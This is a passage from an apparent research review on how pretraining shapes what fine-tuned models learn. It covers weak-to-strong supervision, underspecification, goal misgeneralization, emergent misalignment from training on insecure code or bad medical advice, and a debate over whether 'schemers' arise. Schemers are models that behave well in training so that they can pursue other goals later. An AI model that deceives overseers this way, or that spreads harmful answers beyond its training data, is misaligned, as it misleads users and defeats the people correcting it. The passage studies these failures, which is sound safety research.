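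Some correlation is expected, because the probe also has to generalize from some subjects to others, and a grouping that is hard to learn from a few examples would lower both its score and the fine-tuned model's. But fine-tuning could change every weight, and the fine-tuned model still generalized best on the relations where a linear probe of the pretrained representation generalized best. This suggests that fine-tuning builds on that representation, although it doesn't establish that a better representation causes better generalization.

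### Changing the representation directly

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested for causation in a small artificial world. They pretrained 278 six-layer language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as how far apart two of them are. Cities appeared only under code names, so each model had to infer their positions from the statements. The models differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data.

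Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task, giving the angle between two lines that each join a pair of cities. In each training example, either all the cities were in the Americas or none were, while the main test mixed the two groups. The models' pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another, but their peak accuracy on mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Median accuracy on new examples of the trained kind was 0.89, and models that failed on mixed examples did as well on these as models that succeeded.

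To test whether the representation was responsible, Yang and Park added each city's true coordinates to the model's internal states throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy on mixed examples rose from 0.17 to 0.90. When they shuffled the coordinates among the cities, accuracy stayed at 0.17.

In another experiment, two models that generalized poorly acquired part of a better model's ability to learn the new task when they were trained to copy its internal representation, but not when they were trained to copy its outputs. Training them to match the better model's internal states on ordinary pretraining text, and keeping up this pressure during fine-tuning, raised their accuracy on mixed examples from near the bottom of the range to 0.28 and 0.27. Training them to match its output probabilities instead brought their outputs closer to the better model's, but accuracy on mixed examples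 stayed at about 0.07.

Unlike a map of cities, most of what language models learn has no known correct geometry. Yang and Park still found a similar effect in Pythia-160M, a small language model whose developers pretrained it several times with different random seeds. Copying the deep-layer representation of a strong version into a weak one raised accuracy from 0.256 to 0.403 on unfamiliar questions that combine two facts. Copying early-layer representations had no such effect.

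In another experiment, the pretraining data had no examples relating a city in the Americas to one elsewhere, and the models formed two separate maps. Fine-tuning on the missing relations did not join the maps, and accuracy on mixed examples was only 0.11. Collecting more overlap points, as Shin and colleagues proposed, may therefore help less if pretraining has left the easy and hard patterns in unrelated parts of the representation.

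### Predicting harmful answers before they appear

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, and it affects some questions much more than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had another language model score answers for harmlessness from 0 to 100. After they trained a model on insecure code, its average score on one version of a question about making quick money fell from nearly 100 to 74, while its score on the matching question about a dinner party stayed above 99.

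They then tried to predict these differences from the activations, the numbers the model's layers compute, recorded before the harmful fine-tuning. For each test question, they measured how strongly the activations pointed in each of 150 random directions, and fitted a regression to predict the later harmlessness score. On questions left out of the fit, the regression explained 22% to 52% of the variance. Guessing the average score for every question gave a typical error of 24 to 26.5 points, and the regression reduced this by 3 to 7.6 points. Activations from the original pretrained model, before any training to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, worked about as well as those from the later chat model.

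The pretrained model's default answers predicted much less than the regression did. Their harmlessness scores correlated with those of the misaligned models at about 0.3 on average, or roughly 9% of the variance. The comparison is uneven because the regression used 150 measurements per question and the correlation used one. Activations also encode a question's topic, so the regression may have learned little more than which topics allow harmful answers. The pattern of harm also varied with the fine-tuning data, so the pretrained model cannot account for all of it.

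Zhang and colleagues also tested more directly whether similarity in the earlier model matters. They measured how much of each test prompt's activations lay along the main directions in which the training prompts' activations varied. With more overlap, a test prompt's activations later shifted more like those of the training prompts. For the last token of each prompt at a middle layer, a fitted curve explained 84% of the variation in how closely the shifts matched, compared with about 3% for random directions. At the final layer, it explained only 26%. A kernel set by pretraining would produce this kind of pattern, although the result concerns shifts in activations rather than answers.

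The same harmful data might conceivably yield a better-behaved model under a different training schedule. Zhang and colleagues varied how the learning rate rose and fell while a model trained on risky financial advice. They compared runs, looking for cases where the one that fitted the data better also scored better on alignment or harmlessness. The largest such advantage was 10 to 19 points with 24 test questions, but with more questions it shrank to 1.5 to 2.1 points on 320 harmfulness questions and about 4 points on 200 general ones. In slides about the work, they acknowledge that the schedules may not have led to meaningfully different solutions. These schedules did not produce a better-behaved solution, but the result leaves open whether one exists.

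### Elicitation and salience

Burns and colleagues introduced weak-to-strong training in 2023 and explained it as *elicitation*. They argued that a model that can write complicated code should already represent whether the code does what the user asked, so a weak supervisor's labels only have to draw out that representation and don't have to teach the model anything new.

Averaged over several language tasks, a linear probe trained on true labels reached 72% accuracy on the activations of the pretrained student. Fine-tuning the whole student on true labels reached 82%. When the student was first fine-tuned on weak labels, a probe then trained on true labels reached 78%. Despite their errors, the weak labels had made the true answers easier to read from the activations. The second probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of the student fine-tuned on weak labels, so the student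 represented some truths that its answers did not reflect.

Burns and colleagues warned that these tasks might make elicitation look too easy, since pretraining text probably contained many similar questions with human answers. They tried to address this by testing an image model pretrained on unlabeled images, which still outperformed the weaker image classifier that supervised it.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of the elicitation claim for a two-layer network. In their model, the right answer depends on one direction in the input space. Pretraining has narrowed the search to an s-dimensional subspace but has not identified the direction. Training on the weak model's outputs then finds the direction, and the number of examples needed grows roughly as s^(3/2), regardless of the full input's dimension. The proof assumes that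 pretraining has already found the right subspace and that nearly all the training inputs lie within it. Under those assumptions, it explains how weak labels can draw out a concept.

The research group EleutherAI interprets elicitation in terms of *salience*, meaning how prominent a concept is in the pretrained representation. In this interpretation, salience acts like a Bayesian prior. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, because those rules produced the labels, but a student can still learn the truth if its prior favors the truth strongly enough.

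A student with two features can illustrate this. Let t be the true answer and h the answer from the supervisor's rule, each either +1 or −1. They agree on 80% of inputs, and the label always equals h. The student computes

f = 2w₁t + w₂h

with both weights starting at zero, so the truth is twice as prominent as the rule. The first step of gradient descent on squared error, averaged over all inputs, raises the coefficient of t in proportion to 2² × 0.6 = 2.4, where 0.6 is the correlation between t and the label. It raises the coefficient of h in proportion to 1. The student therefore gives the true answer wherever t and h disagree, even though every label there is wrong. If training continues long enough, the student ends at f = h and copies all the supervisor's mistakes. If the rule had been twice as prominent as the truth, the student would have followed the rule from the first step.

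Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when the student was much larger than its supervisor. The student's accuracy on true labels often improved at first, then dropped before it had finished one pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap than training to the end. This was not a usable method, because finding that moment requires true labels.

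They had more success with an extra loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when these contradict the labels. With their smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. EleutherAI tried the same term with a model of 0.5 billion parameters supervising one of 8 billion. Training with the term beat training with the ordinary loss on 16 of 21 datasets, which is weak evidence of a real effect.

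EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its training data, then trained a fresh copy on the new labels. Two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI adds that, after many rounds, the student might converge on whatever function is most salient to it, even if that function is unrelated to the task.

### What the supervisor adds

A supervisor may also know things that the student does not. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of weak supervisors and strong students on 15 of the tasks that Burns and colleagues used. Before training, they measured how similar each pair's predictions were, beyond the chance agreement expected from the models' accuracies. Students in more similar pairs gained less from training, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. The correlation weakened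 to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student, so that difference accounted for much of the original relationship.

To separate elicitation from the supervisor's knowledge, Goel and colleagues trained another copy of each student on true labels. On questions that this copy got right and the supervisor got wrong, the weakly supervised student was right 71.9% of the time. They attribute this to elicitation, since the supervisor could not have supplied the answer. On questions that the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, which they attribute to the supervisor's knowledge. Some of the 42.2% could be chance, because two students trained on different labels will differ on borderline questions anyway.

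On average, the students' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5% after weak supervision, while training on true labels raised it to 86.3%. A student that answered correctly whenever either the supervisor or the copy trained on true labels did would have reached 89.2%. Students reverted to their initial answers more often on new questions than on the training questions. A supervisor's knowledge can therefore improve a student's answers to the labeled questions without improving its answers to new ones as much.

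Theoretical work suggests why differences between the supervisor and the student help. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) gives the example of a supervisor that identifies a car's brand from its overall design and a student that identifies it from the logo. The supervisor's mistakes depend on design details that have almost nothing to do with the logo, so they act like random noise in the student's training and average out over many examples. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows in a simple nonlinear model that a student can learn easy features of the task from its supervisor while pretraining provides the hard ones.

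A student that differs from its supervisor may still learn the supervisor's mistakes, because it may be able to represent them. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the student's shortfall to patterns that the student's main features can express but the supervisor's cannot. The supervisor gets these patterns wrong, and the student can learn the resulting errors from the labels. A supervisor's accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how well its students will do. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an example with two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 when the supervisors' largest errors fall outside what the student can represent, and 6 when they fall inside it.

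### Which concept the labels pick out

A good representation lets a correction reach the right inputs only if the student connects the labels to the right concept. Suppose the training places in the emblem experiment had all been either European capitals, labeled "crab", or Asian villages, labeled "zebra". The labels would then fit "European or Asian" and "capital or not" equally well, and a probe might read both distinctions perfectly. Munich is in Europe but isn't a capital, so a student that had learned to label by continent would answer "crab", while one that had learned to label by capital status would answer "zebra". Neither high training accuracy nor a better representation of continents would determine which distinction the student learned.

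*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) shows that the prominence of a competing concept, in this case language, can affect how far learning spreads. The researchers trained models on facts in two languages and varied how easily a model could tell the languages apart. In one version, all the text was lowercase. In another, one language was lowercase and the other was in capitals, which made them easy to distinguish. With the same share of facts available in both languages, knowledge carried over best when the languages were hardest to distinguish. Because the facts were the same, this result suggests that a model can represent a fact and still tie it too closely to the language in which it learned it.

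The most important competing concept for a blind spot is the supervisor's own opinion. Burns and colleagues point out that there was no special reason for their large student models to represent the errors of small models. Future models trained on human text will probably represent what people think very well, which would make human mistakes easier to copy. A better pretrained model could therefore learn both the truth and the human simulator that Christiano and colleagues describe more easily, and training on labels that fit both would not favor the truth.

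No amount of unlabeled data can show whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor, either. Li and Cai demonstrate this by constructing two cases with identical inputs, supervisors' labels and trained students, but different true answers. A student trained on the first supervisor's labels has a squared error 1 higher than its supervisor's in one case and 3 lower in the other. In their linear setting, a limited number of true labels can resolve the question, but those labels would have to cover the supervisor's blind spot, where reliable labels are hardest to obtain.

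## Which of the many fitting solutions training picks

Many solutions usually fit the same set of labels, as when the emblem labels fitted both "European or Asian" and "capital or not". A training procedure's *inductive bias* is its tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. This tendency can affect the model's behavior on inputs that receive no corrective gradient as much as the labels do.

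### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do about equally well on new data like the training data. Those models may behave very differently on other data, so retraining can produce a different fault each time. Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of training data that favor the wrong solution. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink helped to predict the labels, so the most accurate model possible would have used it, and retraining would have reproduced the fault.

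D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in their random seed. On standard test images, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on standard images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on pixelated ones. Starting from the same pretrained model only partly reduced this variation. When the researchers fine-tuned one larger pretrained model 30 times, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 points on standard images but 1.9 points on low-contrast ones.

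Comparing seeds reveals only the choices that training makes by chance, so it can't detect preferences that every run shares. All 50 copies did badly on pixelated images, with an average drop of 56 points and a spread of only 2.4. Pixelation destroys detail, which accounts for some of that drop, but shared preferences may account for the rest.

A shared preference can produce skilled behavior aimed at the wrong thing. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe models that remain capable in new situations but use their capabilities for something their trainers didn't intend, even though the training feedback was correct. They define a model's behavior as consistent with a goal if the model performs the corresponding task well, whether or not it represents the goal internally.

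In one experiment, an agent in a simple grid world gained a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which earned nothing but destroyed monsters on contact. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields made sense. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept favoring shields in 200-step episodes, even after destroying all the monsters, and collected fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. They had rarely trained without monsters present, so the rewards did little to distinguish "collect shields" from "collect shields while there are monsters". Training on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

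### The nearest solution

For a linear student, we can work out exactly which solution gradient descent picks. Suppose training starts at weights θ₀ and ends at θ, where the student fits every label, and suppose other weights θ' fit every label too. Moving from θ to θ' changes no checked output, so the difference v = θ' − θ is perpendicular to every checked input's gradient. It is therefore also perpendicular to the total change θ − θ₀, which is a weighted sum of those gradients, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

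‖θ' − θ₀‖² = ‖θ − θ₀‖² + ‖v‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length, or *norm*, of a list of weights. Any other fitting solution is farther from the pretrained weights, so gradient descent ends at the nearest one.

The student with two weights followed this rule, which doesn't guarantee the solution the trainer wants. It went from (−1, 1) to (1, 1), a distance of 2, while the better solution at (1, 2) was √5, or about 2.24, away.

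The result doesn't strictly apply to language models, which aren't exactly linear and usually train with optimizers such as AdamW. But it does suggest comparing two solutions by how far the weights must move to reach each.

### Bad medical advice

Emergent misalignment makes such a comparison possible. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident in 2025, while fine-tuning chat models to write insecure code. Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and unpopular tastes in art and music. In each case, both a narrow solution and a general one fit the training data. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to give harmful answers to all kinds of questions.

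In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked why training tends to find the general solution. Experts surveyed in advance had failed to predict this. The team fine-tuned a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, then tried to make it learn the narrow solution instead.

Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't work well as a way to limit the misalignment to medical advice. The model still became generally misaligned when bad medical advice made up a sixth of the data. Reducing the bad advice to about a twelfth removed the general misalignment, but the model then hardly learned to give bad medical advice either.

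A KL penalty worked better. This training term grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, here the original chat model. The team applied it to examples of good and bad advice on other subjects, while training on the medical examples as before. The table gives approximate rates from an early write-up of the experiments.

| Training | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
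|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | 60% | 40% |
| Diluted with good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with a KL penalty on other subjects | up to 65% | 0% |

A narrow solution therefore exists, and this kind of model can learn it. The penalty had to be strong enough, though. With a weaker one, the model sometimes gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but they reappeared when the team multiplied the newly trained weights by a larger factor. The model had learned the general solution, and the penalty had kept it too weak to show. (A test on general questions can also miss conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt shares features with the bad training examples.)

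The team then compared narrow and general solutions that had survived this check. They did so for three kinds of trained component, all at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. The simplest was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's activations. The others were LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32, where a higher rank allows more complicated changes. They made three comparisons:

- **Efficiency.** They multiplied the trained weights by different factors and recorded the loss on the medical data at each resulting norm. The general solution usually reached its lowest loss at a smaller norm, and that loss was lower than the narrow solution's best.
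- **Stability.** They replaced the trained weights x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is noise perpendicular to x. For example, ε = 0.6 keeps 80% of x and adds 60% of y. At every noise level, the narrow solution's loss rose more.
- **Reversion.** They trained a model to the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty and kept training on the medical data. The model returned to the general solution.

Soligo and colleagues also found that the general solution has more influence on how the model behaves on text like its pretraining data, which suggests that pretraining had already made this solution prominent.

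The reversion test shows where gradient descent leads when nothing keeps the model at the narrow solution. If the narrow and general solutions had fitted the medical data equally well, there would have been little gradient to move the model from one to the other. The general solution therefore fits the data better, which is odd because the narrow solution should be able to give the same answers to medical questions.

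### An imperfect gate

The team's tentative explanation is that the narrow solution requires the model to detect that a question is medical before giving bad advice, whereas the general solution doesn't need this check. If the model sometimes fails to recognize a medical question, it gives good advice where the training data contain bad advice, and cross-entropy penalizes this heavily.

Suppose the general solution gives each training answer a probability of 0.8. Its average loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22. Suppose the narrow solution gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 when the gate opens, which happens on 95% of medical questions, and 0.01 on the other 5%. Its average loss is

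0.95 × (−log 0.9) + 0.05 × (−log 0.01) ≈ 0.10 + 0.23 = 0.33

The narrow solution gives the training answers a higher average probability, about 0.86, but its loss is also higher because it gives a few of them very low probability.

The gate might not fail this often. Language models recognize medical questions easily, and a gate that opened whenever there was any doubt would avoid the large misses, though the model would then give some bad advice on borderline subjects. The team hadn't measured the losses on individual answers that would test the idea. Alternatively, a policy with fewer parts may take less training to work well, which would also give the general solution a lower loss at the end of a short run, even if a longer run could perfect the gate.

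The choice of trained components may have made it unusually hard to limit the behavior to medical questions. A steering vector is the same for every prompt, so it can affect medical answers alone only if later layers respond to it differently in medical contexts. The rank-32 adapter has more freedom, and training it also produced the general solution, but it still acted at a single layer. Training all the weights might make the narrow solution easier to learn.

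In ordinary fine-tuning runs, a better fit also came with broader harm. In most of the model and dataset combinations Zhang and colleagues tried, misalignment on general questions increased roughly logarithmically as the loss on the narrow data fell. This is consistent with their finding that varying the learning-rate schedule did not produce a better-behaved model.

They also trained one model on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public question-and-answer site, and another on the most downvoted. Both became broadly misaligned, although the downvoted answers had a larger effect. The result for upvoted answers is harder to explain by a general tendency toward harm, because good answers contain no harmful policy to generalize. Further training of any kind may wear away some of a chat model's earlier safety training, and researchers may be measuring some of this loss as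 emergent misalignment.

### Sensitivity to length and format

The size of the effect also depends on superficial features of the data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter chat model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also ran the opposite sequence, starting with safe advice. During training, they repeatedly sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model score them.

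Most of the model's apparent rapid recovery from misalignment disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths of the safe and risky answers. The safe answers in the original data were much longer, so they taught the model both to give safe advice and to write at length. The researchers hadn't noticed that the data was underspecified in this way. With that data, about 40 safe examples caused a large drop in misaligned answers, and the model stayed aligned even when it was trained on risky advice again. After the lengths were matched, the second round of risky advice did make the model misaligned again.

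Earlier work had reported a sudden change in the direction of the adapter's weights when misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues saw one such change, but it didn't coincide with the change in behavior, and later rounds of training didn't reproduce it. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is weaker than earlier papers suggest, although they produced the phenomenon themselves. Their experiment doesn't compare narrow and general solutions, so it doesn't refute the finding about them, but it shows why such a comparison needs data matched for length and style. Soligo and colleagues had partly addressed this by making their examples on other subjects as similar in structure as possible to the medical ones.

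Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, question how broadly the general solution applies. They collected 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they measured the distance between a model's activations on each prompt and its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for evilness from 0 to 100. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, so answers to prompts farther from the training data tended to be less evil. Before the harmful fine-tuning, the correlation was only −0.07.

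These correlations probably overstate how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer that gave the best result. For three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts were also closer to the training data, and such prompts give a model more room to answer harmfully. The insecure-code data showed no strong link between open-endedness and distance, so open-endedness can't explain the whole pattern.

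In comparisons by Li and colleagues, changing the format while keeping the content the same reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as code, so that the model completed a function instead of answering a patient.

They also tested Soligo and colleagues' claim that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets end up with the same internal direction for general misalignment. In the model Olmo, the directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of only −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction from its activations cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised the rate to 15.3%. Several solutions may look general when researchers test them on a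 few questions, and the format of the training data helps determine which one a model learns.

Li and colleagues also argue against describing the change as the adoption of an evil persona. When they instructed the original models to be evil, the average correlation between distance and evilness was −0.08, compared with about −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But the correlation varied widely between models. For Olmo, it was −0.66 with the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases in that model.

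The two critiques weaken the claim that these models become uniformly bad. The harm spreads well beyond medicine, but it fades on prompts that the model represents very differently, and a 40% rate on one set of general questions doesn't imply the same rate elsewhere. Neither critique gives another explanation for why a model that had learned the narrow solution returned to the general one.

### The counting argument

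Some people expect bad behavior on unchecked inputs for a reason that requires no experiments. Their argument has three premises:

1. Many policies fit the checked inputs.
2. Most of these policies behave badly on unchecked inputs, because there are few ways to behave well and many ways not to.
3. Training picks a policy roughly in proportion to how many policies of each kind there are.

If all three are true, the student will probably behave badly where nobody checks it.

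Underspecification supports the first premise. The second is true if we count functions. Ten unchecked yes-or-no questions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of answers, and only one is entirely right. But a policy picked at random from those 1,024 gets half right on average, which is guesswork rather than the skilled misbehavior people worry about. To predict skilled misbehavior, we have to count something else, such as goals.

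Joe Carlsmith, who has written a long report on *schemers*, discusses a version of the argument that does this. Schemers are models that behave well in training because doing so helps them pursue some other goal later. Almost any long-term goal could motivate a schemer to earn high rewards, whereas a model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn them, so there are more kinds of schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser form, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer are reason to take the possibility seriously unless something about training makes it unlikely.

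Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never learn anything general. They take the example of a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the training data is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

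Almost all of these solutions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem, yet networks trained on addition problems do generalize to new ones. They would have practically no chance of learning to add if training were equally likely to pick any of the solutions.

Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, even when ordinary training doesn't pick them. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a loss term that rewarded an image classifier for failing on held-out data. This produced networks with nearly perfect accuracy on the training data and roughly chance accuracy on new data. Many had weights close to those of an ordinarily trained network that scored 98.5% on new data.

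Belrose and Pope trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when there is no reason to favor any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who treated every orientation of a falling die as equally likely, for instance, would expect it to often come to rest on a corner. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a model has a separate goal that training could pick from a list, since a model's "goals" may only be a summary of patterns in its behavior. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

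### Weighting the solutions

Defenders of the argument accept that a uniform count of functions gives absurd results. In comments on the essay by Belrose and Pope, several say that one should weight each solution by how strongly training favors it. If W is the total weight of the fitting solutions of a given kind, then

P(bad) = W(bad) / (W(bad) + W(good))

Suppose there is one good solution with weight 1 and 1,000 bad ones. If each bad solution has a weight of 1/100,000, their total weight is 0.01 and the probability of a bad outcome is about 1%. If each has a weight of 1/100, the total is 10 and the probability is about 91%. We therefore can't calculate the probability from the number of bad solutions without also knowing the weights.

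One way to weight the functions is to count how many settings of the network's parameters produce each one. A simple function needs only part of the network, so the rest can vary and many settings produce it. A function that memorizes each answer separately uses more of the network, so fewer settings produce it. This count favors learning to add over memorizing 992 sums, so the overfitting example no longer refutes the counting argument. But nobody can yet do this count for the goals or policies of a real language model.

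The commenters disagree about what the corrected argument implies. Some hold that under any reasonable weighting, unintended goals far outweigh the intended one. Another asks what counting the goals adds once the weights decide the outcome, and points to an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Their agent trained in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. When they placed the coin at random in a couple of percent of training episodes, the agent learned the intended policy, although countless strange policies would also have fitted those episodes.

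The defenders reply that such examples are weak evidence about schemers, because a schemer with any goal would also have collected the coins. This objection is fair if the model understands its training well enough to plan around it. A model without that understanding can't adopt a policy of pretending, so the evidence from simpler systems is more relevant to it.

In the medical experiments, which bear on the disputed third premise, models trained on similar data develop similar internal directions, and their answers become less harmful as questions differ more from the training prompts. If training sampled evenly from all the solutions that fit the bad medical advice, answers to other questions would follow no pattern. Training therefore strongly favors some solutions, in partly predictable ways, as Belrose and Pope maintain.

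The same experiments are evidence against a more optimistic claim in their essay, that deep learning is strongly biased toward generalizing as people want. The chat model already answered nonmedical questions well and could have kept doing so while fitting the medical examples, but training on those examples made its other answers worse. A preference for broad rules helps when the examples are correct sums but does damage when they are harmful advice. Developers also revise their data when a model generalizes badly, so finished products succeed partly because of that work.

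Selective misbehavior can also require a gate, here between inputs the supervisor can judge and inputs it can't. If such gates are hard to learn, correct labels on the checked inputs should tend to improve behavior in the blind spot too, which is the opposite of what the counting argument predicts. But this depends on where the student starts. A student that already behaves worse in the blind spot doesn't have to learn a gate, because the nearest solution may preserve that difference. Selective misbehavior can also be trained in, as Soligo and colleagues showed by adding a training term that penalized changes outside the one area where their model behaved badly.

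## What a model learns from labels and rewards that carry no information

The bad medical advice had a consistent pattern for the model to learn, but labels and rewards in a supervisor's blind spot may not, because they don't depend on which answer is right. Repeated coin-flip labels pull the probability of a single answer toward 50%, but a student that trains on many inputs can also learn a general habit from uninformative labels and apply it to new inputs. Random rewards have sometimes raised a model's test scores almost as much as accurate rewards.

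### The best constant answer

Suppose a student had to give the same output c for every input. The best it could do is the *optimal constant solution*, the output with the lowest average loss over the N training labels:

c* = argmin over c of (1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ)

Under cross-entropy, the optimal constant prediction is the frequency of each label. If 70% of the labels are yes, it assigns yes a probability of 0.7. Under squared error, the optimal constant is the average label.

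Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that neural networks' predictions often move toward this constant as inputs become less like the training data. They used eight datasets, including corrupted photographs, sketches of objects, faces, skin lesions and product reviews. They measured how unusual a test set was by training a small classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the networks' predictions tended to be to the optimal constant. The trend held for three loss functions.

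Each layer of a network multiplies its incoming features by a weight matrix and adds a bias, a set of numbers that is the same for every input. After training, the matrices respond mostly to the directions in which the training features vary. The features of an unusual input lie partly outside those directions, so the product is smaller, and the signal weakens further in later layers. The biases then determine most of the output. Kang and colleagues calculated their networks' output with all the features at a late layer set to zero, and it closely matched the optimal constant.

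Some of the networks predicted both a mean and a variance, and for these the optimal constant has a large variance. Their predicted variance grew on unusual inputs, which would not happen if outputs simply shrank toward zero. The tendency toward the optimal constant has exceptions, such as adversarial inputs (inputs altered to fool the network), and the researchers do not claim to know exactly when it holds.

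### Questions the student cannot answer

A language model already has default answers before fine-tuning, so the average of all its fine-tuning labels need not become its default. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that the new default comes from *unfamiliar* examples, which require knowledge that the pretrained model lacks. The model has difficulty learning the answers to these examples, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of answer they usually have. The researchers use the term "blind guess" for the fixed prediction that, whatever the input, gives the lowest loss on the unfamiliar examples alone. They predicted that the model would reuse this guess on new questions it could not answer.

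They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They counted a question as less familiar if the pretrained model, given a few examples of the task, assigned the right answer a lower probability. In the first training set, the letters A to D were equally common as answers. In the second, they were equally common for familiar questions, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. After training, the models from both sets favored the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% each for B and C, whichever letter was right.

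An experiment with trivia questions showed that it matters which training questions are labeled "I don't know", as well as how many. One model learned to give this answer to unfamiliar training questions, and it gave the answer more often as new questions became less familiar. Another model trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, but they were assigned regardless of familiarity, and it gave the answer at the same rate however familiar a new question was.

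In reinforcement learning, the best blind guess depends on the rewards. Suppose a right answer earns +2 and a wrong one −3. A student that guesses at random among four options earns an average of

¼ × 2 + ¾ × (−3) = −1.75

Suppose a model earns 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. If it is right with probability p, answering earns 5p − 3 on average. When abstaining also earns −3, guessing is better whenever the model has any chance of being right. When abstaining earns 0, the model should abstain unless p is above 0.6, even on questions where it has some idea of the answer. Kang and colleagues trained models with both reward schemes. On unfamiliar questions, the models increasingly guessed under the first scheme and increasingly abstained under the second.

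Reward models, which often supervise the next stage of training, also give uninformed scores to unfamiliar answers. When the unfamiliar examples in a reward model's training data were all correct answers, it learned to give high scores to unfamiliar answers, whether they were right or wrong. When those examples were all incorrect, it learned to give low scores. In later experiments on longer texts, Kang and colleagues found that overly high scores tend to do more harm than overly low ones.

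Llama 2 7B is small and old by current standards. The argument about the loss doesn't depend on the model's size, but it assumes that the model cannot memorize the unfamiliar answers. With enough capacity and training time, a model can memorize them, and training then pushes it less toward a blind guess. The models in Mehri and Schütze's emblem experiment memorized every training label, and some of their mistakes on new subjects followed similarities in the pretrained representation instead of a single default.

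### Questions the supervisor cannot judge

A question can be too hard for the supervisor but easy for the student. The student then already has a good answer, which uninformative labels may or may not displace. The blind-guess experiments don't cover this case, because they measured familiarity by what the student could answer.

Suppose a student model can answer every yes-or-no question correctly. Its supervisor labels 80% of the questions correctly and flips a coin for the other 20%, which it cannot judge. If the student treats all the questions alike, the label matches its answer 90% of the time, so it learns to give the right answer a probability of 0.9 on every question. Its average loss is about 0.33. If the student can distinguish the questions that the supervisor cannot judge, it can give the right answer a probability of 0.5 on those and close to 1 on the rest. Its average loss then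 falls to 0.2 × log 2, or about 0.14.

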